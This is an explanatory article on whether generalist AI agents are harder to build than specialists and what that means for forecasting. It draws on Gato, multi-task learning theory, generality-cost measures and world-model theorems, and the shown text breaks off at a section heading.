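# How hard generalist AI agents are to build compared with specialists, and what this means for timelines

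## What does it mean for a generalist agent to be harder to build?

An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal and observes their results, in software, in a game or in the physical world. A specialist is a model trained or tuned for one task or field. A generalist is a single model that uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a neural network does) for many tasks or fields. People who forecast AI want to know whether a generalist is much harder to build than an equally strong specialist, because the answer affects how soon general-purpose agents could follow specialists. The question is ambiguous because "general" has two meanings, "harder" has at least three, and the size of any gap depends on which specialist is used for comparison.

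The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024. Autonomy, goals and an effect on some environment appear in all seven, but generality does not, so a system can be an agent and still be very narrow. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from plain language models with the example of booking a flight. A language model can explain how to do it, while an agent goes to the airline's website, fills in the form and completes the purchase.

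AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a specialist. It learned from the games of professional players and then from games against itself, and it can only play Go. The usual example of a generalist is Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). One network with one set of weights plays Atari video games, captions images, holds a conversation and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Words, patches of an image, button presses and the forces at a robot's joints all become numbered tokens in one long sequence, and the network learns to predict the next word or action. A recorded demonstration at the start of the sequence indicates which task to do.

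Generality is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from 0 to 5, with AlphaGo at 1, a Waymo self-driving car at 2 (it handles all the tasks involved in driving, but only driving) and ChatGPT-3.5 at 3. Level 4 would cover most human cognitive work, and level 5 all of it. The labels "specialist" and "generalist" are therefore relative, so a network that plays fifty Atari games is a generalist compared with a program for Pong but a specialist compared with Gato.

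### How developers train them

Most recent agents begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large and varied body of data, such as the text of the public web, before training for any particular task. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller set of data for a specific task or field. *RoboCat* (2023), for instance, describes a robot-arm agent that its developers trained on 240 tasks and then fine-tuned on 13 more.

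In imitation learning, the training data are recordings of a person or program doing the task well, and the network learns to take the same action in the same situation. Gato learned its games and simulated robot tasks this way. Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents performing these tasks and found it effective to keep only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent trained this way can become better than any available teacher, whereas one trained to imitate usually struggles to do better than the demonstrations it copies.

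Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the behaviour of one or more teacher models, so specialists can be used to train a generalist. *SEAgent* (2025) did this with agents that operate computer programs. It first used reinforcement learning to train one model on all the programs at once, but that model performed worse than separate specialists. It then trained a specialist for each program, fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' successful runs, and gave that model more reinforcement learning across all the programs. This second generalist beat both the first one and the specialists' combined performance, though building it also required training the specialists. Whether generality lowered performance therefore depended on the training method, which is a reason to be careful with any single estimate of how much harder generalists are to build.

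### Two senses of "general"

Gato, with its 604 tasks, is general in the sense that it can do many tasks its developers trained it on. When people call a colleague versatile, they usually also mean that she picks up unfamiliar work quickly.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces both ideas back to the founders of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI by the tasks that machines can perform. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, thought machines should do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Chollet argues that success in Minsky's sense is poor evidence of success in McCarthy's, since developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can give a system as much skill at a given task as they like. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a program can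 play well without any such ability. The worry applies to generalists too, because a laboratory could add 604 skills one after another and end up with a system that learns the 605th no faster than before.

Reed and colleagues proposed separately that one agent can become capable at a large number of tasks and that developers can then adapt it to still more tasks with little extra data. Newer attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) also separate these two senses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) grades AI systems from 0% to 100% and treats the capacity to keep learning new information as a separate item from, say, mathematical ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also lists learning under its own heading, which includes learning from rewards and punishments and learning by watching others. Zhang and colleagues combine both senses by defining a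 generalizable agent as one that performs consistently well across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially ones that its fine-tuning data did not contain.

The practical way to tell the senses apart is to test an agent on held-out tasks, which developers keep out of training. An agent can have a high average score on the tasks it was trained on and still fail every held-out one.

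### Three kinds of cost

A network of fixed size may score lower when it has to do more tasks. All 604 of Gato's tasks had to share about 1.2 billion parameters (weights). The model was kept to that size because a larger one could not have controlled a real robot fast enough. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with a hypothetical booking agent. A specialist might get 95% of airline reservations right but do badly at hotels and car hire, while an agent for flights, hotels, restaurants and events might get 80% right on flights and 75% overall.

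If the size isn't fixed, developers can try to recover the lost points with a larger model. Reed and colleagues suggest that added capacity might close Gato's gap to the specialist agents on Atari, but a larger model generally takes more computation to train. The added difficulty can then be expressed as a compute multiple, which is how many times as much training computation the generalist needs to match the specialists. Suppose three specialists took 100 units of computation each and the generalist matches them after 450. The multiple is 1.5 against the three specialists together and 4.5 against any one of them, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used.

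A generalist is also harder to build because each added task requires more data and engineering. For RoboCat, people had to steer the robot by hand to record between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations for each real task used in fine-tuning. At 500 apiece, a thousand such tasks would take half a million demonstrations, and cheaper chips would not speed up the recording. Language models avoided this problem for a while because the public web covers so many subjects. The essay *large language models are general but not that general*, on the DeepLearning.AI site, attributes the breadth of these models to the web and adds that progress got harder once developers had used nearly all of it. After pretraining on the whole public web, a model still struggles with certain writing styles that many editors could adopt, and it can't use simple websites reliably.

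A thousand robot specialists would also need demonstrations for a thousand tasks, so this third difficulty comes from covering many tasks, whether with one model or many. The generalist is harder to build in this respect only if developers have to do extra work to fit each task in beside the others, and it is easier if what it learned on earlier tasks reduces the data it needs for the next. Generality in McCarthy's sense would make this difficulty small.

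### The generality cost as a number

For the loss of points there is a simple formula. Zhang and colleagues, who call the quantity "Generalizability Cost", proposed it as a measure that researchers ought to report; they did not measure it themselves. For $n$ tasks,

$$GC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A_i^{\text{specialist}} - A_i^{\text{generalist}}\right)$$

where $A_i^{\text{specialist}}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ of an agent whose training data came from that task alone, and $A_i^{\text{generalist}}$ is the accuracy on the same task of one agent whose data spanned all $n$.

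In an invented example, three specialists score 90, 80 and 70 on their own tasks, and a generalist scores 88, 81 and 65 on the same tasks. The differences are 2, −1 and 5, and the generality cost is their average, 2 points.

The middle task has a minus sign because a generalist can beat a specialist at the specialist's own job. If that happens often enough, the total turns negative. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes test tasks in which general-purpose language models have overtaken the specialist model, and an agent does best not to use the specialist.

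An average also hides differences between tasks. In the invented case, most of the loss falls on one task, so the average of 2 is little use to somebody who needs that task done. Zhang and colleagues cite a real web agent that scored 43.1% overall, but 61.3% on forum tasks and only 14.6% on content management. They recommend reporting the standard deviation across tasks as well. That helps, but the standard deviation partly reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The invented generalist's scores have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, but the specialists' scores already have one of about 8.2.

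A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, either, and five points near the top of a scale can be much harder to gain than five in the middle. Researchers therefore often rescale scores before comparing them. Reed and colleagues set a random player at 0% and the specialist expert at 100% on each task, while studies that merge several models into one commonly divide the merged model's score by the specialist's.

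### Which specialist?

The formula requires a specialist's score for every task, and several different scores could be used. The table keeps the invented generalist from above and changes only the scores it is compared with.

| Task | Generalist | Specialist of the same size, trained on the same data for that task | Best published system | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 90 | 95 | 85 |
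| B | 81 | 80 | 85 | 82 |
| C | 65 | 70 | 80 | 58 |
| Average gap | | 2 | 8.7 | −3 |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Only the comparison with a specialist of the same size, trained on the same data for its task, isolates the effect of generality on the scores. The best published system may have had more data, a better training method or ten times the computation, so the 8.7-point difference could reflect those advantages as well as generality. The human column measures the distance to human performance, which a user may well care about more than the effect of generality.

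In published results, too, the size of the gap between generalists and specialists depends on the comparison chosen. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) presents a generalist that reached 14.1% of the expert agent's score on a set of 57 Atari games. Measured against human players, the same performance came to 37.6%, and the agent beat the average human in 21 games. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent follows written instructions, Gato scored 75%. Reed and colleagues found only two published systems to compare it with, both trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations. These scored 77% and 90%, so the gap is either 2 or 15 points.

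Gato's Atari results show why it is worth training a like-for-like specialist. The single-game agents that supplied Gato's training data outperformed it, but they learned by reinforcement and Gato learned by imitation. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the training method could account for some of the difference. They also trained a model on Atari alone, which beat human scores in 44 games, while Gato matched or beat the human average in 23. The Atari-only model did not have to chat, caption images or control a robot arm. Comparing Gato with it probably gives a better estimate of how much performance Gato lost to breadth, although the Atari-only model is itself a generalist among games.

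All of these choices also depend on whether the generalist has to be a single model. An agent can instead be a language model that calls specialist programs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* tests such arrangements and reports how much of the gap between the language model and the specialist the agent closes. This share is $(S-B)/(R-B)$, where $B$ is the language model's score on its own, $R$ is the specialist's and $S$ is the agent's. If the language model alone scores 60, the specialist 80 and the agent 75, the agent has closed three quarters of the gap. That agent is not a generalist by the definition used here, because it uses several sets of weights, but a customer might not notice or care.

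### Why a forecaster wants the number

Suppose a forecaster expects that by some year there will be a good specialist for every task in an ordinary office job. If generality adds almost no difficulty, one model that does the whole job should arrive at about the same time, and if generality makes the model easier to build, it could arrive first. If generality adds a lot of difficulty, there will be a combination lag between having a specialist for every task and having one model that does them all. A score gap is little help in estimating the length of that lag. A compute multiple is more useful, since a forecaster who knows how fast training computation grows can convert it into years. The labour of adding tasks one at a time is harder to convert, and it could account for the longest part of the lag if new skills keep needing new data. The lag also matters less to anyone forecasting economic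 effects who thinks a team of specialists, each calling on the others, could do the job before any single model can.

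## Why might learning many tasks in one network cost something, or help?

In theory, learning many tasks in one network could either hurt or help. The tasks compete for a limited number of weights, and a change to the weights that improves one task can harm another. But tasks also have structure in common, so what a network learns from one may reduce the data it needs for the next. No theorem gives the size of the net effect, so the theory is useful mainly for identifying what that effect depends on.

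### Limited capacity

A network with a fixed number of weights can distinguish only a limited number of situations. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) formalizes this limit for models that predict the next token of a text, assuming the world has a finite number of possible states. Treating two states as the same raises a model's loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) only if the next token's probabilities differ between them, because the model's best prediction is then a blend of the two. Dalla Riva proves that when no setting of the weights can keep apart all the states that the training tasks distinguish, the loss stays above the lowest possible value however long training continues.

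Learning a new task may require a model to make new distinctions, and it still needs all the ones its earlier tasks required. For example, an agent that books flights doesn't need to tell two hotels apart until it also has to book rooms. A new task requires no new distinctions if it relies only on ones the network already makes. The capacity a generalist needs therefore depends on how much its tasks overlap as well as how many there are.

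When a network lacks the capacity to learn all its tasks well, some tasks will probably lose more performance than others. Dalla Riva shows that a model penalised for complexity does best by merging two groups of states whenever separating them would improve prediction by less than the penalty. This is an idealisation, and Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training works this way. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests something similar, using a toy problem whose skills differ in frequency. The weights that serve frequent skills appear to change much faster, so limited time, data and parameters go to common skills before rare ones. If large generalists behave similarly, they will lose the most performance on their rarest tasks.

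### Conflicting gradients

Even a network with enough capacity has to find good weights. Training does this with the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Two tasks have two gradients, $g_A$ and $g_B$, and joint training (training one model on both tasks at once) typically follows their average. The cosine of the angle between them measures how well they agree:

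$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert \, \lVert g_B \rVert}$$

The cosine between two tasks' gradients is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients conflict when the cosine is negative, which means that a small step that follows task A's gradient to lower A's loss will raise task B's loss.

In an invented example, a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and trains on two tasks. Task A has the loss $(x-3)^2 + (y-1)^2$ and task B has the loss $(x+1)^2 + (y-1)^2$. Both losses are lowest at $y = 1$, but A's is lowest at $x = 3$ and B's at $x = -1$. Both weights start at 0, where the gradients are $(-6, -2)$ for A and $(2, -2)$ for B, with a cosine similarity of about −0.45. The average gradient is $(-2, -2)$, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to $(0.2, 0.2)$. A's loss falls from 10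 to 8.48, while B's rises from 2 to 2.08. Training on B alone at the same learning rate would have cut its loss to 1.28.

If joint training continues, it ends at $x = 1$, $y = 1$, where each task has a loss of 4. Two specialists would each have reached 0. A third weight would let each task have its own $x$ while still sharing $y$. Extra capacity can therefore remove a conflict that would otherwise be permanent.

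The cosine describes only one moment in training. If the same network starts at $x = 5$, $y = 0$, the cosine is about 0.96, because both losses fall as $x$ decreases. Conflict partway through a run may only slow training, which would raise the compute multiple without lowering the final scores. Still, researchers have measured negative transfer between Atari games, and training on several algorithms together can amplify numerical instability.

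### Shared structure

Caruana described the opposite effect in 1997 under the name multi-task learning. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) summarises the method as giving a network extra outputs and training them on related tasks to improve its performance on one reference task. For example, a network that predicts one disease from a set of laboratory tests might also have to predict several others from the same tests. All the outputs draw on the same internal features, which are quantities the network computes from its input, so training on the other diseases helps to form features that the network can use to predict the first. A developer who wanted only a specialist could therefore have reason to train it on several tasks.

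Baxter worked out how much data this sharing can save. His example is handwriting. A step that straightens and centres the image of a character helps with every character, so a learner that has found this step needs fewer examples of each new one. For neural-network features, Baxter proved that the number of examples required per task is at most of the order

$$m = O\!\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

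Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible sets of features. The examples needed to find good features are divided among all the tasks. The table uses invented values, $a = 100$ and $b = 10{,}000$, and ignores the constant hidden by the O-notation.

| Tasks | Examples per task, trained together | Total, trained together | Total, separate specialists |
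|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 110,000 | 10,100,000 |

If robot skills behaved like this, a developer would soon need far fewer demonstrations per task than RoboCat's developers had to record. Baxter also showed that features that work well on enough training tasks (on the order of $b$) are likely to work on new tasks of the same kind, which is generality in McCarthy's sense. In one experiment Baxter recounts, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

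Baxter assumes that the tasks come from a single environment of related tasks, and the saving depends on one set of features suiting them all. If every new task needed its own features, $b$ would grow along with $n$ and the saving would disappear. The guarantee also concerns how well success on the training examples carries over to new ones, so it is little help if the network fits its training tasks badly, as it might when their gradients conflict. Baxter counts examples and not computation, so a generalist could need less data than the specialists and still need more computing power.

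### No free lunch

Theorems from the 1990s seem to rule out good generalists. A learner that must answer yes or no for two inputs it has never seen faces four possible pairs of correct answers. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so it averages 50%. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. In another version of the result, every learner has some task on which it does badly and a different learner does perfectly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that people regularly cite these results to argue that each problem needs a specially designed learner.

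That conclusion doesn't follow, because Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the inputs, and almost all of these have no pattern. Under that average, the examples a learner has seen carry no information about the rest, so a specialist does no better than a generalist. A practical generalist should be judged by its performance on problems that people want solved.

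Goldblum and colleagues argue that such problems share a structure, which they describe with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Random data are nearly always incompressible. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if the labels of a large enough dataset are random, no model of bounded size can do appreciably better than guessing. But they also show that trained networks can compress the real labels of several image and tabular datasets to well below their original size, even after counting the bits needed to store the network itself.

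Networks seem to favour simple patterns too, including in fields they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did provably better than chance on new examples, even though the images had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

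This is a good answer to the claim that every field needs its own kind of learner. It is weaker evidence about generalists as defined here, because one learning method can suit many fields even if developers have to train a new network for each. The image-recognition networks shared a design, but no single set of weights had to handle both airline delays and web clicks. Even with the no-free-lunch objection answered, putting everything in one network could still have large drawbacks.

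### What an agent with many goals must learn

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. By this they mean estimates of how likely each action is to take the environment from one state to another.

Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent may fail sometimes, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. Under these conditions, the agent's choices of action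 determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each true transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof relies on either-or goals. If the robot sets off to find the engineer, that is evidence that this plan is more likely to work than the other. An observer who presents enough such goals can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The agent must therefore contain this information, whatever its design or training.

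For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1 when goals have up to 51 sub-goals and at most 0.01 when they have up to 5,001. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one needs goals with up to 101 sub-goals for the same guarantee of 0.1. If an event has a probability of only 1%, the bound at 51 sub-goals is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about the event. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals must come true immediately after its first action can be optimal without having learned any of the transition probabilities.

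The theorem assumes that an agent performs well on every goal. Real agents do not, so Richens and colleagues tested a case in which the assumption fails. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the world models recovered from them still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This result is encouraging, though the environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents less general than the original proof required.

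Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise across many real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. An agent with a single goal might avoid this by learning a fixed routine, so the theorem supports the idea that generalists have more to learn. But the minimum an agent must learn depends more on the environment than on the number of tasks. An accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good behaviour for any goal in the same environment, so an agent that has learned many tasks there might need hardly any new knowledge for another, though it could need a lot for a new environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

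### When a generalist loses nothing

Dalla Riva also gives a condition under which a generalist matches every specialist. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could achieve, given that text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a generalist trains on an equal mixture of tasks and its excess loss on the mixture is exactly zero. Excess loss is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero on every task. No specialist can therefore beat the generalist on any of those tasks.

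This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. A model that meets it has enough capacity for every distinction that matters, and training has found the right weights, so the two main reasons a generalist might do worse are already absent. Dalla Riva also assumes a finite set of world states and an ideal decoder, which makes the best possible use of whatever distinctions the model has. He states that the underlying theorem describes the best achievable solution and does not show that ordinary training will reach it. An average excess close to zero isn't enough either, because an average of 0.01 over 100 tasks could mean an excess of 1 on a single task, where a specialist might be far better.

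The theorem does show that learning many tasks doesn't inevitably make a network perform worse. Any loss of performance from breadth in a next-token predictor must come from limited capacity, imperfect training or too little data, and developers can work on all of these.

### Narrow skills that need broad training

A generalist is sometimes easier to train than a specialist. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found that when a skill builds on simpler skills, a network trained only on the final skill may never learn it.

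Michaud and colleagues' test uses strings of zeros and ones, with 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit is linked to its own group of four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to determine whether the number of ones in the linked group is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do this for all 16 linked bits together, which is much harder to learn directly. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, and most of those 27 needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

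The likely explanation is that the first layer of the network learns the four simple answers and the next layer combines them, so the network never has to solve the 16-bit problem from scratch. If so, a second hidden layer should help, and it did. The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers, while those with one succeeded 19 times out of 40 and learned much more slowly.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. The helpful tasks were also exact components of the target, so a developer who knew the components could teach only those. Broad training has a clearer advantage when nobody knows the components, which may well be true of skills such as writing software or proving theorems.

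If narrow skills need broad training, the practical way to get a small specialist may be to build a generalist first and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They deleted some of its neurons and other components, then retrained what was left on Python code. For a given size and amount of new data, the resulting model predicted Python code better than a small model trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger model. They describe the finding as tentative, and the comparison doesn't count the training of the original general model. The result still raises the possibility that in some fields the generalist will come first, leaving no combination lag.

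The deletions also cast some doubt on the idea that a network divides its capacity among tasks. After moderate retraining, models that had lost components at random did about as well as models that had lost the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. The network's Python ability apparently wasn't stored in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one this method could find. One explanation Michaud and colleagues discuss is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. If so, learning a new task could make existing features slightly noisier without displacing any.

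### Telling the effects apart

Nobody can calculate $a$ and $b$ for office work, or list every state that a household robot must distinguish, so the penalty for generality has to be estimated by training real networks. The theories predict different patterns in the results. If limited capacity causes the gap between a generalist and same-size specialists, the gap should shrink as all the networks grow and be widest on rare tasks. If gradient conflict causes it, a large generalist might eventually match the specialists' scores but need many more training steps, which an experiment that reports only final scores would miss. If the tasks share features, the generalist should have its biggest advantage where examples are scarcest, and the specialists should catch up as they get more data. If skills build on one another, more data of the same kind may not help the specialist catch up at all.

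## What happened when one network learned many games and robot tasks?

In experiments published between 2018 and 2026, single networks learned dozens or hundreds of tasks, but their performance relative to specialists varied widely. Shared networks did much worse than specialists across Atari games and about as well when stacking blocks with a robot arm. Across 30 tasks in one simulated 3D world, one slightly outscored the specialists. Part of the gap on Atari came from a fault in the training method, which researchers fixed.

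Gato, DeepMind's 2022 network, covered the widest range of tasks in these experiments. It is small by current standards, but DeepMind also trained versions of the same network on narrower sets of tasks, which makes the effect of breadth easier to see.

### How Gato turns everything into tokens

Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, so its input must be a sequence of tokens. It splits text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 and gives each fragment a number from 0 to 31,999. It cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel squares, and a small image-processing network turns each square into a list of numbers. An Atari button press is already a whole number and needs little conversion.

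Robot joint angles and torques (twisting forces) are harder to turn into tokens because they can take any value in a range. Gato compresses sensor readings into the range from −1 to 1, which its actions already fall within, and divides that range into 1,024 equal bins. The token is the bin's number plus 32,000, which keeps it separate from the text tokens. For example, a torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

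Each moment of a task is represented by observation tokens, a separator and action tokens. To act, Gato produces the action tokens one at a time, a program converts them back into button presses or torques, and the environment returns the next observation. The network can process 1,024 tokens at once. A single image can take up more than 100 of them, so in some tasks Gato can use only the last few moments.

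The common format doesn't make the tasks alike, because a torque and a word can appear in the same sequence without having anything useful in common.

### What the 604 tasks were

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task. On over 450 of the 604 tasks, it scored above 50% on a scale where random play is 0% and the expert's score is 100%. Average scores varied widely between families of tasks, as this selection shows.

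| Family of tasks | Number of tasks | Gato's average, as % of expert |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab (first-person 3D world) | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies), joint positions given | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL (simulated walkers with different limbs) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen (randomly generated games) | 16 | 60.8 |
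| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, images only | 28 | 26.3 |

The first three rows contain 345 tasks, so they probably supply most of the 450. DeepMind Lab alone supplies 254, and its "expert" was itself a generalist. Reed and colleagues trained one agent jointly on 18 levels, then recorded it on those levels and 237 it had not trained on. Gato's 91.4% therefore measures how well it copied another generalist. Specialists trained on individual levels might have set a much higher standard.

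On Atari, each game had its own expert, and Gato averaged only 30.9%. Working from images can't fully explain the low score, because Gato also worked from images in DeepMind Lab. One difference is that the DeepMind Lab levels all take place in the same kind of 3D world, while Atari games differ in their graphics, controls and winning strategies.

### What Gato lost on Atari

The most informative comparison is with the Atari-only model, which had the same design as Gato and the same 1.18 billion parameters. It beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so in 23. In the seven games where it did not, the experts that supplied the training data also scored below the human average. The Atari-only model therefore beat the average human in every game where its training data contained play that good, and Gato did so in about half of them.

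Limited capacity is one explanation. Another is that Gato trained less on these games. Only 9.5% of its training sequences came from the 51 games, and another 10% came from a second set of Atari games. Gato trained on about 524 billion tokens, so roughly 50 billion came from the 51 games, enough to go through those recordings about 40 times. If the Atari-only model trained for the same number of steps, it went through them about 400 times. Longer training could make up for this difference without a larger model.

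Reed and colleagues also trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same number of training tokens, the larger versions scored clearly higher on average across the families of tasks. This supports their view that a bigger Gato would do better on Atari. But they did not train the Atari-only model at several sizes, which might also have improved its scores. The results therefore don't show how much larger Gato would need to be to catch up.

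These comparisons can also hide positive transfer, where training on one game improves performance on another. Gato learned by imitating experts, and an imitator seldom outperforms the expert it copies, so transfer could bring Gato closer to the expert's score but would rarely raise it above that score. A generalist that learned from rewards could have used the same transfer to beat the specialists.

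Imitation also hides some of the compute needed to build a generalist. Training Gato took about four days on a 16-by-16 grid of Google's TPU v3 chips, but that doesn't include training the experts it imitated. For Atari, this meant training a separate reinforcement learning agent on each game for 200 million steps. This matters for forecasting because a generalist built this way can't arrive before the specialists it learns from. Its compute multiple should also include their training.

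A network trained to imitate many specialists doesn't always perform much worse than they do. In a separate experiment, Reed and colleagues trained a specialist for each of the 50 Meta-World tasks, then trained one network on recordings of all 50 specialists. The network had 79 million parameters, a fifteenth of Gato's size, and succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average. Because all 50 tasks use the same simulated arm, much of what the network learns for one is probably useful for the others.

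### Stacking blocks with a real robot

Gato did about as well as a specialist at stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The arm had to place a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The blocks had irregular shapes, and five sets of three shapes were missing from the training data. Reed and colleagues report that Gato succeeded in 50.2% of its attempts with these new shapes, compared with 49% for an earlier specialist that also learned by imitation. Gato made 200 attempts with each set, 1,000 in all, so its success rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to tell the two agents apart.

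In another version of the test, the agents could train on the same shapes they would face later. An earlier version of Gato averaged 75.6% and the specialist 74.6%. Gato was therefore 1 point better on average, but the gap varied widely between sets of blocks. On the first set, Gato succeeded 58% of the time and the specialist 75.6%, while on the fifth, Gato reached 95.1% and the specialist 78.3%.

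Gato did no worse than the specialist at stacking with a real robot but much worse than the experts on Atari, and differences in training may help explain why. Recordings of the real robot made up 1.33% of Gato's training sequences, while the 51 main Atari games shared 9.5%, or under 0.2% each. Stacking therefore had about seven times as much training data as a typical game, and Gato had also trained on a simulated version of the same robot. The stacking specialist also learned by imitation, as Gato did, so that comparison doesn't mix the effect of breadth with that of the training method, as the Atari comparison does.

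Gato could also learn a new stacking task quickly. People spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, an arrangement missing from the original data. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new task often reached the blue block and sometimes lifted it, but completed a stable stack only once in 200 attempts.

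This is a large advantage for pretraining, but probably not for pretraining on Gato's full range of tasks. Reed and colleagues compared several versions of the 364-million-parameter network on unfamiliar shapes in simulation, and the version trained only on stacking data did best overall. Training on Atari games, captions and conversations apparently didn't improve the robot's performance, at least in a network of that size.

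### Four tasks that Gato had never practised

To test whether broad training helps with unfamiliar tasks, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of Gato's data: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, completing an assembly task with a simulated arm, collecting green apples before gold ones in a DeepMind Lab level, and playing the Atari game Boxing.

"A Generalist Agent" compared four ways to prepare a 364-million-parameter network for a task held out of its training data. One network was pretrained on all the remaining data, one on data from the same family as the held-out task, and one on text and images with no control tasks. The fourth had no pretraining. Each then learned the held-out task from between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations.

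| Held-out task | Which start worked best | Effect of text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | All data, then the same family | None |
| Assembly | All data, by a smaller margin over the same family | Harmful |
| Apples in order | The same family was already enough to get near the maximum score | Helpful |
| Boxing | No pretraining | No benefit |

Broad pretraining beat narrow pretraining on two of the four tasks. The results of pretraining on text and images fit the idea that transfer depends on shared structure. The pole and assembly tasks give the agent numbers instead of pictures, so knowledge of pictures is little help, while DeepMind Lab's images look fairly natural. For Boxing, Reed and colleagues suspect that the game's graphics are too unlike the rest of the data. Even pretraining on the other Atari games didn't help, so a shared console and set of buttons evidently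 don't guarantee positive transfer.

All four tests required fine-tuning. A more flexible agent might have learned each task from a demonstration placed in its input, with no change to its weights. Reed and colleagues tried this with Gato in new environments and saw no significant improvement. Most demonstrations were too long for Gato's 1,024-token input, which may partly explain the failure. Still, Gato was much more general in Minsky's sense (many tasks) than in McCarthy's (new ones).

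### When generalists learn from rewards

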